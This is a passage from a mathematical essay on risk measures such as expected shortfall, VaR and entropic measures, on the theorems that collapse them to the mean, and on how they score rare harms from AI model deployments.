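For example, the minimum of two law-invariant convex risk measures respects the convex order but need not be convex. The theorem therefore applies to an evaluator who runs two tests and reports the milder result.

### How a coin toss proves it

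Liebrich's proof relies on a fact about the convex order. For any bounded harm X and any non-constant Z with mean zero and finitely many values, E[X] + tZ is above X in convex order if t is large enough.

For example, let X be a harm of 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1, and let Z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then 1 + 99Z is 100 or −98 with equal probability. This is a more spread-out version of X, because we get the same distribution by starting from X and, whenever X is 0, adding a zero-mean gamble that gives 100 with probability 98/198 and −98 with probability 100/198. The total probability of 100 is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 98/198 = 0.5.

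Now suppose that every positive multiple of the coin Z scores at most zero. By cash-additivity, 1 + 99Z then scores at most 1. X is less spread out than 1 + 99Z, so it also scores at most 1. No score can be below the mean, which is 1 for X, so X scores exactly 1. The same argument works for a harm of 10,000 with probability 0.0001, which also has a mean of 1, if the coin is multiplied by 9,999 instead of 99.

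For a general Z, the multiple t is large enough if the lowest value of E[X] + tZ is no higher than the lowest value of X, and the average of the other values of E[X] + tZ is at least the highest value of X. Lower semicontinuity then extends the result to unbounded harms.

It remains to get from a fixed rate to a harm with mean zero. Suppose ρ(tZ) = at for every real t, and let U = E[Z] − Z, which has mean zero. For t ≥ 0,

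ρ(tU) = tE[Z] + ρ(−tZ) = t(E[Z] − a).

Since ρ(Z) = a is at least the mean of Z, this is at most zero. Every positive multiple of U therefore scores at most zero, so the coin-toss argument applies with U in place of the coin.

That calculation uses the fixed rate at −t, and the theorem would be false without negative multiples, because every coherent measure, including ES, has a fixed rate for positive ones. The example deployment in the first section has an ES of 46 at the 95% level, so a fixed rate in both directions would require a score of −46 when the harm changes sign. The actual ES after the sign change is 0, because the reversed harm is 0 in 90% of months and these months fill the worst 5%. An evaluator who only scales harms up can therefore keep using ES. The mean becomes the only option when the evaluator uses net figures, such as harm relative to a baseline or harm minus benefit,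 and wants gains and losses to count at the same rate.

The fixed rate must also hold at every size. Consider the measure

ρ(X) = the larger of E[X] and ES₉₅(X) − 50,

where ES₉₅ is ES at 95%. This is a normalised, law-invariant convex risk measure. It gives the example deployment a score of 2.8 and the reversed harm a score of −2.8, exactly like the mean. But if the harm becomes ten times as large, the score is 460 − 50 = 410, while the mean is only 28. An evaluator can therefore charge a fixed rate for small exposures and still let the tail decide for large ones. This option is not available with a coherent measure, for which a fixed rate at one size implies a fixed rate at all sizes.

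### Noise that averages out

The version with mean zero matches a natural requirement about measurement error. Human or automated graders assign severities to a model's answers, and their errors may average zero. An evaluator might require that such errors, however large, leave the aggregate unchanged.

Liebrich's theorem shows that a weaker form of this demand is enough to leave only the mean. For each harm c that is certain, there need only be one non-constant Z with mean zero such that ρ(c + tZ) ≤ ρ(c) for every t ≥ 0, and Z may be different for each c.

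The demand fails because a loss distribution does not show where its spread comes from. If every answer does a harm of 5 and the grader's error is +20 or −20 with equal probability, the recorded harm is 25 or −15, and ES at 95% is 25. An accurately graded model that did a harm of 25 half the time and a benefit of 15 otherwise would have the same loss distribution. A better remedy is to average several gradings of each answer before applying the risk measure, which reduces the grader's error and keeps the model's own variation.

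Without cash-additivity, the requirement that mean-zero noise leave the score unchanged implies only that the score is some function of the mean, so it still ignores the tail. Bellini and colleagues give the example of a rule that meets this requirement but equals the mean only when the mean is positive, and is zero otherwise.

If a normalised convex measure ρ gives any multiple of the noise Z a positive score, the scores of larger multiples increase without limit, because ρ(tZ)/t cannot fall as t grows. Liebrich connects this with a property that Herdegen, Khan and Munari call sensitivity to large losses, which requires that any position with a possible loss become unacceptable at a large enough scale. Within this class, every measure except the mean has the property for all non-constant harms with mean zero, while the mean has it for none of them.

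### Totals from separate reports

A company's teams may each report the loss distribution of their own deployment and leave it to someone else to work out the risk of the total. Many totals are consistent with the separate reports, but a risk measure could still give all of them the same number. Wang and Wu (2020), in *Dependence and Risk Attitudes*, call such indifference dependence neutrality. For a risk measure it means that

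ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X + Z) whenever Y and Z have the same distribution.

They prove that risk neutrality follows, so the mean is the only risk measure with this property. In *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (2025), Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues prove the same equivalence for preferences in general, including those that leave some pairs of prospects unranked.

To see what a dependence-neutral evaluator would overlook, take two deployments that each have a 5% chance of a harm of 100:

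| How the failures coincide | Total harm | Mean | VaR 95% | ES 95% | Entropic, g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 200 with probability 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 200 | 140.1 |
| Independently | 100 with probability 0.095, 200 with probability 0.0025 | 10 | 100 | 105 | 85.0 |
| Never together | 100 with probability 0.10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 55.1 |

If the two deployments fail together with probability q, ES of the total is 100 + 2,000q, so each percentage point of joint failure adds 20. VaR moves the wrong way and is lowest when the deployments always fail together, because the chance of any harm is then only 5%.

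An evaluator who assumes independence gets an ES of 105 in all three cases, which is nearly right in the last and far too low in the first. The safe figure is the sum of the separate ES values, here 200. It is exact if the deployments fail together, which is a realistic possibility when a common cause can affect both.

The proof by Maccheroni and colleagues depends on the fact that a harm has mean zero exactly when it has the same distribution as the difference of two identically distributed harms. Liebrich calls the proof of this fact highly involved, but a simple case shows the idea.

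Suppose two deployments each cause a harm equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. If the second harm is always 99 minus the first, the total is always 99. In another arrangement, the second harm is 98 minus the first, except when the first is 99, in which case the second is also 99. The total is then 98 with probability 0.99 and 198 with probability 0.01. Each deployment has the same loss distribution in both arrangements, so a dependence-neutral measure must give both totals a score of 99. Subtracting 98 from the second total leaves a harm of 100 with probability 0.01, whose score must be 1, which is its mean.

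The same construction works for any harm with n equally likely values x₁, …, xₙ. Let m be their average and let sₖ be the sum of the first k deviations from m, with s₀ = 0. Let k be chosen uniformly at random from 1 to n, and set Y = sₖ and Z = sₖ₋₁. The deviations sum to zero, so sₙ = s₀, and Y and Z have the same distribution. The harm itself is xₖ = m − Z + Y. Replacing Y with Z leaves m, so the harm's score must be m. Monotonicity extends this result to all other bounded harms, since each lies between two harms of this kind whose means can be made arbitrarily close.

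This argument doesn't use convexity or the convex order, so a measure like VaR cannot be dependence-neutral either. But dependence neutrality must hold for all harms, whereas Liebrich's theorem requires a fixed rate for only one harm.

Maccheroni and colleagues also show that risk neutrality follows from a condition that looks weaker, which is always being indifferent between full insurance and a payment with the same distribution. Suppose a company faces a 5% chance of losing 100. An insurance policy that pays 100 exactly when the loss occurs removes the risk. A lottery ticket that pays 100 with a 5% chance, independently of the loss, has the same distribution of payments but leaves the company with a 4.75% chance of a net loss of 100. ES at 95% is 0 with the policy and 95 with the ticket.

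The corresponding mistake for AI systems is to credit a safeguard for how often it works without checking whether it works when the model fails. A filter that blocks 95% of test attacks may miss exactly the ones the model would answer.

### Scoring in stages

An evaluator with many deployments might work in two stages: score each deployment, then treat the scores as harms and apply a risk measure to them. Stage consistency requires the result to equal the score of all the harm taken together:

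ρ(X) = ρ(R), where R is the score of X given what the first stage reveals.

The mean has this property, but ES does not. Suppose a deployment has a 5% chance of running with a flawed filter. If the filter is flawed, 5% of sessions cause a harm of 100; otherwise, none do. A random session then has a 0.25% chance of causing that harm.

| Measure | In two stages | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
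| ES 95% | 100 | 5 |
| Entropic, g = 0.05 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Worst case | 100 | 100 |

With the flaw, ES is 100. This score has a probability of exactly 5%, so ES of the scores is also 100. In effect, the evaluator has taken the worst 5% of sessions within the worst 5% of deployments, which is the worst 0.25% overall. Staged ES can also be too low. In the previous section's pass-or-fail example, it is 10, while ES of the pooled traffic is 14.5.

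Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, determine which measures pass this test. Restated for losses, their theorem concerns a family of risk measures for bounded harms, one for each stage. Each is monotone and normalised, and each is cash-additive even for amounts that earlier stages have revealed. Fresh continuous randomness enters at every stage. Suppose also that

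- the overall measure is law-invariant;
- the family is stage-consistent;
- the overall measure is positive for any harm that is a positive constant on an event of positive probability and zero elsewhere.

Then the overall measure is the entropic measure for some g, where g may be negative, g = 0 gives the mean, and g = ∞ gives the worst case. It is convex if g ≥ 0 and coherent only if g is 0 or ∞. Law-invariant convex measures automatically satisfy the last condition in the list, so an evaluator who starts from convexity doesn't need to check it.

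The original theorem assumes infinitely many stages. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves that two stages are enough, without assuming convexity or continuity. The result therefore covers the ordinary practice of scoring deployments and then scoring the scores. For coherent measures, Shapiro and Li attribute the same conclusion to Kupper and Schachermayer and to a 2012 paper by Shapiro: law-invariant coherent measures for the separate stages combine into a single law-invariant coherent measure only for the mean and the worst case.

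Part of the reason is that stage consistency makes the risk scores of independent harms add up. Let the first stage reveal X and the second reveal an independent harm Y. Once X is known, the score of X + Y is X + ρ(Y), so the overall score is ρ(X) + ρ(Y). In the table of two deployments, the entropic score of the independent total is twice the 42.5 for each deployment alone. To add up in the same way, the ES of the total would have to be 200, but it is 105.

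Requiring coherence as well rules out almost every measure except the mean. The total of n independent copies of X scores nρ(X), so by proportional scaling their average scores ρ(X) for every n. But as n grows, the average settles near E[X], and its score under ES also approaches E[X]. ES can therefore satisfy both requirements only if it equals the mean. The worst case satisfies both without equalling the mean, because there is always some tiny chance that all n copies take values near the maximum. The argument does not apply to other entropic measures because they do not scale proportionally.

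Weighted averages of entropic measures are also additive for independent harms, so additivity alone does not single out one entropic measure. Kupper and Schachermayer complete the proof by showing that the scores of small coin tosses determine every other score. Let h be the score of a harm that is +e or −e with equal probability, and consider a random walk whose steps are such tosses minus h. Each step scores zero, so by stage consistency the walk's final position scores the same as its starting point, even if a rule stops the walk early. With small steps and a suitable stopping rule, the final position can have nearly the same distribution as any given bounded harm. An entropic measure with the right g also scores the coin toss h and is stage-consistent, so it gives the walk the same scores. Letting the steps shrink shows that the original measure and the entropic one agree on every bounded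 harm.

*Dynamic risk measures* (2010) considers entropic measures whose g can change with time and information, and finds that they are stage-consistent only when g is constant. If the team assessing the flawed deployment uses g = 0.1 and head office uses 0.05, the staged score is 19.2. Scoring the same harm all at once gives 6.3 at g = 0.05 and 40.3 at g = 0.1, so the staged score matches neither.

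### Weaker rules for stages

An evaluator might require consistent verdicts instead of consistent scores. If a system is sure to be judged acceptable after the first stage, it should be judged acceptable now, and likewise for unacceptable. Kupper and Schachermayer report Weber's result that a law-invariant convex measure with this property must be a shortfall risk measure. Such a measure is the smallest amount m for which E[l(X − m)] stays within a fixed limit, where l is an increasing loss function. The entropic measure is the case where l is exponential. ES is not a shortfall risk measure, because two deployments can be acceptable under ES while their pool is not, as in the pass-or-fail example. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) shows that requiring full stage consistency of a shortfall measure narrows l to a one-parameter family.

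Giving up cash-additivity also allows measures other than the mean. According to Kupper and Schachermayer, a measure that is stage-consistent, law-invariant, strictly monotone and meets some continuity condition then has the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for an increasing function u. This is the guaranteed harm that is as bad as X for someone who averages u. An evaluator could choose u to give severe harms more weight, but adding a guaranteed harm c would no longer always add c to the score.

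A third possibility is to weaken law invariance. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that it is too strong when information arrives in stages, because it ignores when the uncertainty resolves. They propose adapted law invariance, which requires two harms to have the same score only when their distributions match and information about them arrives in the same way. Under a mild continuity condition, a stage-consistent measure with this property can use any suitable law-invariant risk measure at each stage, including ES.

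However, staged ES can give different scores to identical overall distributions. A harm of 100 with probability 0.0025 has a staged ES of 5 if 0.25% of deployments cause it in every session, or if every deployment causes it in 0.25% of sessions. But if 5% of deployments cause it in 5% of their sessions, the staged ES is 100. The much higher risk to users of the flawed deployments could be a reason to treat this last arrangement differently, but that reason applies even more strongly to the first arrangement, where users of the faulty deployments are worse off and the score is only 5. An evaluator who adopts staged ES therefore has to justify the choice of stages as well as the level.

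## Does expected shortfall avoid the collapse?

Expected shortfall (ES) avoids the collapse at every level p strictly between 0 and 1, and at these levels it violates each condition that would force it to equal the mean. At p = 0 it is the mean, and at p = 1 it is the worst case. But if harm is rare enough, ES is a fixed multiple of the mean, so it still ranks AI systems exactly as the mean does.

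### How ES escapes each condition

ES fails the averaging rule for pooled traffic because it is concave on distributions, and strictly concave for some pairs of deployments. Pooling the harmless deployment A with the harmful deployment B gave an ES of 100, while the average of their separate ES values was 50.

A fixed rate for an uncertain harm Z would require ES(Z) + ES(−Z) = 0, but this sum is positive for every non-constant Z. The main step is to show that ES exceeds the mean, for which Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, give a short proof. Restated for losses, it splits the mean at level p:

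E[X] = (1 − p)ESₚ(X) + ∫₀ᵖ VaRᵤ(X) du ≤ (1 − p)ESₚ(X) + p VaRₚ(X) ≤ ESₚ(X).

The first inequality holds because no quantile below p exceeds VaRₚ(X), and the second because ES is at least VaR at the same level. If both were equalities, X would be constant. So for a non-constant Z, ESₚ(Z) > E[Z] and ESₚ(−Z) > −E[Z], and adding these gives ESₚ(Z) + ESₚ(−Z) > 0.

ES(−Z) is minus the average of Z over the best fraction 1 − p of outcomes, so the sum ES(Z) + ES(−Z) is the gap between the average of the worst 1 − p and the average of the best 1 − p. For a harm of 100 with probability 0.01, this gap is 20 at the 95% level and about 1.05 at the 5% level. It disappears only as p goes to zero.

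ES also responds to dependence, as the two deployments with a 5% chance of failure showed. The response depends on how much the tails overlap. Tselishchev notes that the ES of a total reaches the sum of the separate ES values when the worst cases coincide. If two deployments have their worst months at different times, the ES of their total can fall short of that sum even when their harms are closely related in ordinary months.

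### Every law-invariant convex measure consists of ES values

ES has a special place among the measures that avoid the collapse, because it is the building block for all of them. Hamel gives the general result, known as the Kusuoka representation. On bounded harms, and under mild conditions on the probability space, the law-invariant convex risk measures are exactly those of the form

ρ(X) = the largest value of ∫ ESₚ(X) m(dp) − π(m) over all weightings m.

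A weighting m spreads a total weight of 1 over the levels from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The penalty π(m) is nonnegative, and an infinite penalty excludes the weighting. In 2001, Shigeo Kusuoka proved the coherent case, in which every penalty is either zero or infinite. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi proved the general case.

The formula follows from the earlier description of a convex risk measure as a worst case over probability models Q. Under law invariance, the penalty for Q depends only on how much Q changes the probabilities, not on which outcomes it changes. The worst case therefore puts the largest increases on the worst outcomes. The expected harm under Q is then an average of the quantiles of X, with weights that never fall as the quantiles rise. Such weights can be built by adding step functions, each a multiple of the weights for ES at some level.

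Pichler and Shapiro (2012), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, give the exact formula for converting m into weights on quantiles. If m puts weight cᵢ on level pᵢ, then the weight on the quantile at u is the sum of cᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all levels pᵢ up to u. For example, 0.9 times the mean plus 0.1 times ES at 95% gives a weight of 0.9 + 0.1/0.05 = 2.9 to the worst 5% of outcomes and 0.9 to the other 95%.

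| Risk measure | Weightings with a finite penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | All weight on level 0 | None |
| ES at level p | All weight on level p | None |
| Spectral measure | One fixed weighting | None |
| Larger of two spectral measures | Two fixed weightings | None |
| Entropic measure | Every weighting with finite relative entropy | 1/g times the relative entropy of the outcome weights |
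| Worst case | Every weighting | None |

Different sets of weightings can produce the same coherent measure, but Pichler and Shapiro prove that each measure has a unique smallest closed set. For a spectral measure, that set contains a single weighting.

The representation also gives a simple test for the collapse. A normalised measure is the mean only if every weighting except the one entirely on level 0 has an infinite penalty. If any other weighting had a finite penalty, scaling up a non-constant harm would increase the weighted ES faster than the mean without changing the penalty, so the score would eventually exceed the mean. Liebrich calls results of this kind dual collapse results. By this test, 0.999 times the mean plus 0.001 times ES at 50% avoids the collapse, although it is barely more cautious than the mean.

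### When harm is rare, ES is the mean in different units

ES gives every quantile above p the same weight, 1/(1 − p), so within the worst 1 − p of outcomes it is a plain average. Two harms with the same tail average get the same score even if one has a much worse extreme. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with two normally distributed losses. The first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have an ES of about 1.33 at 99%, but the second spreads much further into the tail.

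For harms that are usually zero, the problem is more serious. Suppose X ≥ 0 and harm occurs with probability at most 1 − p. Then X is zero with probability at least p, so VaRᵤ(X) = 0 for every u up to p. The mean is the integral of all the quantiles, which gives

E[X] = ∫₀¹ VaRᵤ(X) du = ∫ₚ¹ VaRᵤ(X) du = (1 − p)ESₚ(X),

and so ESₚ(X) = E[X]/(1 − p).

If the probability of harm is greater than 1 − p, some quantiles below p are positive and ES is less than E[X]/(1 − p). Among models with the same mean, ES at 95% therefore gives the same score, 20 times the mean, to every model that causes harm in at most 5% of cases, however rare the harm is. Models that cause harm more often score lower.

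This matters for AI evaluations because most queries to a language model cause no harm. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, ES per answer is 20 times the mean at the 95% level and 100 times at the 99% level. If each model is harmful in at most 5% of its answers, an evaluator who replaces a limit of 1 on the mean with a limit of 20 on ES at the 95% level will approve the same models as before.

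A small harm b that every answer causes, such as a wasted minute, does little to prevent the collapse. If anything worse than b has probability at most 1 − p, cash-additivity gives ESₚ(X) = b + (E[X] − b)/(1 − p), so expected shortfall ranks models with the same b in the same order as the mean does.

In this range, ES also loses two of its three differences from the mean. If two deployments each cause harm in at most 5% of sessions, so does any mixture of them, and the ES of the pooled traffic at 95% is the average of the separate values. ES also stops responding to dependence if the total harm is rare enough. Suppose two deployments each have a 2% chance of a harm of 100. The mean total is 4 and the chance of any harm is at most 4%, whether the deployments always fail together, fail independently or never fail together. ES at 95% is therefore 80 in all three cases, so it can't help an evaluator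 detect a common cause. The entropic measure with g = 0.05 does differ, at 121.8 if the deployments always fail together and 38.6 if they never do.

The Kusuoka representation extends the same argument well beyond ES. If a law-invariant convex measure uses only ES levels up to 99%, each weighting reduces to a multiple of the mean for any non-negative harm with a probability of 1% or less, so the score depends only on the mean. The measure avoids the collapse in general, but not for these rare harms, which may be the ones evaluators care about most.

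### Three models with the same mean

Three hypothetical models each cause an average harm of 1 per session. The steady model causes a harm of 1 in every session, the middle model causes a harm of 20 with probability 0.05, and the disaster model causes a harm of 1,000 with probability 0.001.

| Measure | Steady | Middle | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VaR 95% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR 99.9% | 1 | 20 | 0 |
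| ES 95% | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| ES 99.9% | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Larger of ES 95% and ES 99.9% − 100 | 1 | 20 | 900 |
| Second-order ES 95% | 1 | 20 | 39.6 |
| Entropic, g = 0.01 | 1 | 1.1 | 314 |
| Maximum | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |

ES at 95% separates the steady model from the other two but gives those two the same score. If developers reduced the disaster's harm from 1,000 to 900 without changing its probability, the disaster model's ES would fall to 18, and it would rank as safer than the middle model.

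For a harm of size k with probability q, ESₚ is the mean, kq, divided by 1 − p until p reaches 1 − q, and k from then on. The middle and disaster models have the same mean, so their ES ties at every level up to 95%. There the middle model levels off at 20, while the disaster model's ES keeps rising until it reaches 1,000 at 99.9%.

VaR is no substitute for ES, because under the same assumptions that make ES a multiple of the mean, VaR is zero however large the harm. At the 95% level, VaR ranks the steady model as the most harmful of the three. At 99.9%, the disaster model's VaR is still zero, but at a slightly higher level it jumps to 1,000.

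At 95%, VaR assigns a fixed rate of 0 to the disaster model's harm, because VaR is 0 for every positive or negative multiple of that harm. This satisfies the linearity condition that reduces a risk measure to the mean in the theorems above. VaR does not reduce to the mean because it is not consistent with the convex order, which is a weakness in a risk measure.

### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is a stricter level. For ES to distinguish two rare harms by size, 1 − p must be smaller than the probability of at least one of them. The levels used in finance are little help here. According to Burzoni and colleagues, banking regulators chose ES at 97.5% for market risk, and the Swiss test for insurers uses ES at 99%. Trading portfolios lose money on many days, so those levels seem to fall well within the range of actual losses. For a model that causes harm once in a thousand sessions,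 ES at either level is a multiple of the mean.

A stricter level also just moves the boundary. ES at 99.9% distinguishes the middle model from the disaster model, but it gives the disaster model the same score, 1,000, as a model that causes a harm of 10,000 with probability 0.0001. It also gives 1,000 to a model that causes a harm of 1,000 in every session, a thousand times as often as the disaster model does. A strict level recovers the size of the disaster by discarding information about its frequency, and it leaves few observations for estimating the score.

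Measuring ES at several levels keeps both kinds of information. The adjusted ES of Burzoni and colleagues is the largest value of ESₚ(X) − g(p) over all levels p, where the allowance g(p) rises with p. If an evaluator sets the allowance to 0 at 95% and 100 at 99.9%, with no condition at higher levels, the result is the measure in the table. With a limit of 50, a model passes only if its ES is at most 50 at 95% and at most 150 at 99.9%, so the disaster model fails and the other two pass. In the example of the two normal losses, adding a second condition at 99.75% with an allowance of 0.1 raises the score of the more spread-out loss to about 1.45 and leaves the other at 1.33.

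Burzoni and colleagues also compared ES at 95% with an adjusted version on daily returns of two American stock indices from 1999 to mid-2020. The two measures were close for most of that time, but the adjusted one was visibly higher around the crises of 2000, 2008 and early 2020. They chose its levels and allowance only for illustration, so the comparison does not show that these settings are good.

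The allowances need a justification, and one way to provide it is to take them from a benchmark. If g(p) is the current model's ES at each level, a replacement passes only if its ES is no higher at any level. Everyone who judges models by the average of an increasing convex function of harm would then agree that a replacement that passes is at least as good as the current model. With the middle model as the benchmark, the steady model scores 0 and passes, while the disaster model scores 980. The rule is strict enough to reject a replacement that causes a harm of 21 with probability 0.02. This replacement has less than half the mean harm of the middle model, but it scores 1 and fails because its worst harm is slightly larger.

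Adjusted ES is convex, but it is coherent only when it reduces to ordinary ES. *Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) extends the adjustment to other families of measures and identifies conditions under which the resulting measures are coherent, which gives an evaluator who needs proportional scaling options besides ordinary ES.

Spectral measures are coherent from the start. They keep a single score and give more weight to worse outcomes within the tail. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* proves that weighted averages of VaR with rising weights, possibly including a share of the worst case, are the only coherent law-invariant measures that are additive for comonotone harms. One example is the family of higher-order expected shortfalls in *Probability equivalent level of Value at Risk and higher-order Expected Shortfalls* (2022):

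ESₚ,ₙ(X) = n/(1 − p) × ∫ ((u − p)/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹ VaRᵤ(X) du, with u running from p to 1.

With n = 1 this is ordinary ES. With n = 2 the weights rise linearly from 0 at the start of the tail to 2/(1 − p) at its end. This breaks the tie, since the disaster model scores 39.6 and the middle one scores 20. With n = 10 the disaster model scores 183.

But any spectral measure whose weights have a maximum w gives a non-negative harm a score of at most w times its mean. For n = 2 at the 95% level, that ceiling is 40 times the mean, and the disaster model's score is already close to it. Making the disaster ten times larger and ten times rarer would hardly change its score. The weights must grow without limit for the measure to keep distinguishing such harms. For example, the weights 1/(2√(1 − u)) give the three models scores of 1, 4.5 and 31.6, and a harm that has mean 1 and occurs with probability q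 scores 1/√q. However, with unbounded weights, the score can be infinite for a harm whose mean is finite.

With spectral weights, an evaluator must also choose a whole curve instead of one level. Fröhlich and Williamson argue that no objective rule for combining risk measures can remove this choice, because there are essentially as many legitimate rules as risk measures. A developer who picks the curve after seeing the results could probably find one that favours its model.

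The entropic measure has no fixed ceiling relative to the mean, and it separates the disaster model from the middle one. However, it barely separates the middle model from the steady one, which score 1.1 and 1. The exponential weights become strong only when the harm is large compared with 1/g, which is 100 here, so the choice of g determines which harms count as severe. At g = 0.001 the disaster model scores 1.7, and at g = 0.1 it scores 931. Because g depends on the unit of harm, anyone who rescales the severity grades must also rescale g.

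The maximum needs no parameter, but it gives a harm of 1,000 the same score whether it happens once in a trillion sessions or in every session. A language model that samples its answers gives at least a tiny probability to a vast range of texts, so nearly every capable model would get the top score on a severity scale with a top grade. The maximum would then be useless for choosing between them.

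### Sensitivity to large losses

So far the rare harms have never been negative. An evaluator who subtracts benefits from harm faces another weakness of ES, which is its lack of sensitivity to large losses. In symbols, this property, mentioned earlier, requires that

if X has any chance of being positive, then ρ(tX) > 0 for every sufficiently large t.

Expected shortfall (ES) fails this test. Suppose a product feature causes a harm of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise brings a benefit of 25. The worst 5% of outcomes contain the 1% with the harm and another 4% with the benefit, so ES at 95% is (0.01 × 100 − 0.04 × 25)/0.05 = 0. If the harm and the benefit are both a million times larger, the feature causes a harm of 100 million with probability 0.01, and ES is still 0. Since the ES of a sum is at most the sum of the ES values, a company could add this feature to any product, at any scale,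 without raising the product's ES.

Herdegen and colleagues consider this kind of compensation questionable because the gains and losses occur in different scenarios. They also point out that a bank's creditors bear the risk of default but don't share directly in its surplus. The same objection applies to AI if the people harmed in a disaster are not those who benefit the rest of the time.

Which measures pass depends on the harms considered. If harm is never negative, ES passes and VaR fails, since VaR is zero for a rare harm, however large. The mean also passes, so the test does not break the tie between the middle and disaster models in this case. If benefits count but the expected net harm is zero or positive, ES still passes because it is strictly above the mean for every non-constant harm. The mean fails when benefits and harms balance on average.

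Herdegen and colleagues prove that, with no restriction on the benefits, the maximum is the only cash-additive measure that scales in proportion to the losses and is fully sensitive to large ones. Requiring both coherence and this sensitivity therefore makes the measure collapse to the maximum instead of the mean.

Measures that do not scale in proportion can pass. The entropic measure does. With g = 0.01, the feature scores −22.5 at its original size, −9.4 at four times that size and 57 at five times. Adjusted ES passes exactly when the allowance is finite at every level below 100%. The version in the table fails because it sets no condition above 99.9%, but a version whose allowance comes from a benchmark model with finite mean harm passes. *ρ-arbitrage and ρ-consistent pricing for star-shaped risk measures* (2022) proposes another variant, Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, which stays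 close to ES and also passes. An evaluator who uses any of these measures gives up proportional scaling, which was already the most disputable of the axioms.

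## Does the tail survive when harm is added up over many queries?

When an evaluator applies a risk measure to the sum of many independent harms, the result can be close to the mean even if the measure meets none of the conditions that force it to equal the mean. This is because harms above and below the average largely cancel in the sum. Suppose each query to a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harm of 1. ES at 95% is 20 times the mean for one query, but only 2% above the mean for the total of 100 million independent queries. A small chance that all the queries go wrong for the same reason is enough to raise ES well above the mean again.

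### How independent harms average out

Let S be the total of n independent harms, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The total has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n, so S = nμ + σ√n × S*, where S* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ES is cash-additive and scales in proportion, which gives

ES(S) = nμ + σ√n × ES(S*).

By the central limit theorem, the distribution of S* approaches the standard normal distribution as n grows. The ES of a standard normal variable at level p is its density at the p-quantile divided by 1 − p. At 95% this is 0.103/0.05 = 2.06, so

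ES₉₅(S) ≈ nμ + 2.06σ√n.

Föllmer and Knispel (2011) prove this square-root law in *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios*. They assume that the harms have very light tails, but their argument for ES uses only finite variance.

With 100 million queries, the expected number of harms is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100, so ES is about 10,200. Raising the level to 99.9% increases the factor from 2.06 to 3.37, but ES rises only to about 10,300. For rare harms of equal size, the ratio of ES to the mean is roughly 1 + 2.06/√N, where N is the expected number of harms. The number of queries affects this ratio only through N.

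Föllmer and Knispel extend the law from ES to spectral measures whose weights on the extreme tail do not grow too fast, with another constant in place of 2.06. Even the spectral measure with weights 1/(2√(1 − u)), which could separate the rare disaster from milder harms in the previous section, satisfies this condition. They also extend the law to many convex measures. The maximum is an exception, since the worst possible total is always n times the worst single harm. An evaluator who uses 0.99 times the mean plus 0.01 times the maximum would give the 100 million queries a score of 1,009,900, almost all of it from the event that every query goes wrong independently, which will never happen.

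Convexity plays no part in the basic effect. Nendel (2026), in *Asymptotic Behaviour of Unexpected Losses and Risk Ratios for Co-Monotonic Alternatives*, considers any monotone, cash-additive measure with ρ(0) = 0. He proves that its value for an average approaches the mean whenever the average itself does, apart from a condition on heavy tails, if and only if ρ(tX) goes to zero with t for every non-negative harm X. Any measure that scales in proportion has this property, including VaR. (For bounded harms he needs a stronger continuity condition, which the maximum fails.)

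The theorem assumes that the average converges, and Nendel stresses that this depends on the harms' joint distribution as well as their individual distributions. The average converges if the harms are uncorrelated and have bounded variances, as long as no single harm keeps a fixed share of the total weight. A laboratory whose model answers millions of routine questions and also controls one power grid may not meet that last condition.

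### A 1% chance of a common cause

Now suppose there is a 1% chance of a common cause, such as a faulty update, that raises the harm probability of every query from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Given the state of the model, the queries are still independent. With 100 million queries, there will be about 10,000 harms if the update is sound and about 1,000,000 if it is faulty. The mean is

0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 19,900.

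The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% with the fault and another 4% without it, which have slightly more than 10,000 harms. ES at 95% is therefore about

(0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.04 × 10,200)/0.05 ≈ 208,000.

The common cause doubles the mean and multiplies ES by 20. VaR at 95% barely moves.

| Number of queries | ES 95% / mean, independent | ES 95% / mean, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
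| 10 thousand | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| 1 million | 1.21 | 10.54 |
| 100 million | 1.02 | 10.46 |
| 10 billion | 1.002 | 10.45 |

As with the single system of unknown type discussed earlier, more traffic averages out random variation between queries but not variation in the model's state. At a large enough scale, pooling all the harm and applying ES therefore gives the same result as taking the mean in each state and then applying ES across the states.

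This requires only slight dependence. In the example, the correlation between the harms from any two queries is about 0.005, which would be hard to notice in a test of a few thousand pairs. Nendel compares a well-diversified total with one in which the same harms all rise and fall together. For a coherent law-invariant measure, the ratio of the second total's risk to the first's approaches the risk of a single harm divided by its mean. For a rare harm and ES at 95%, that ratio is 20. If an evaluator knows only that each of 100 million queries has a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, the ES of the total could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 200,000.

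The calculation also needs a probability for the fault, which the evaluator may not have. Föllmer and Knispel handle this case by taking the highest risk over a class of probability models, with the harms independent under each. As the number of harms grows, the risk per harm approaches the highest mean under any of the models. An evaluator who considers both harm rates possible but won't assign the fault a probability would therefore report about 1,002,000 instead of 208,000.

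### Expected and unexpected harm in AI agents

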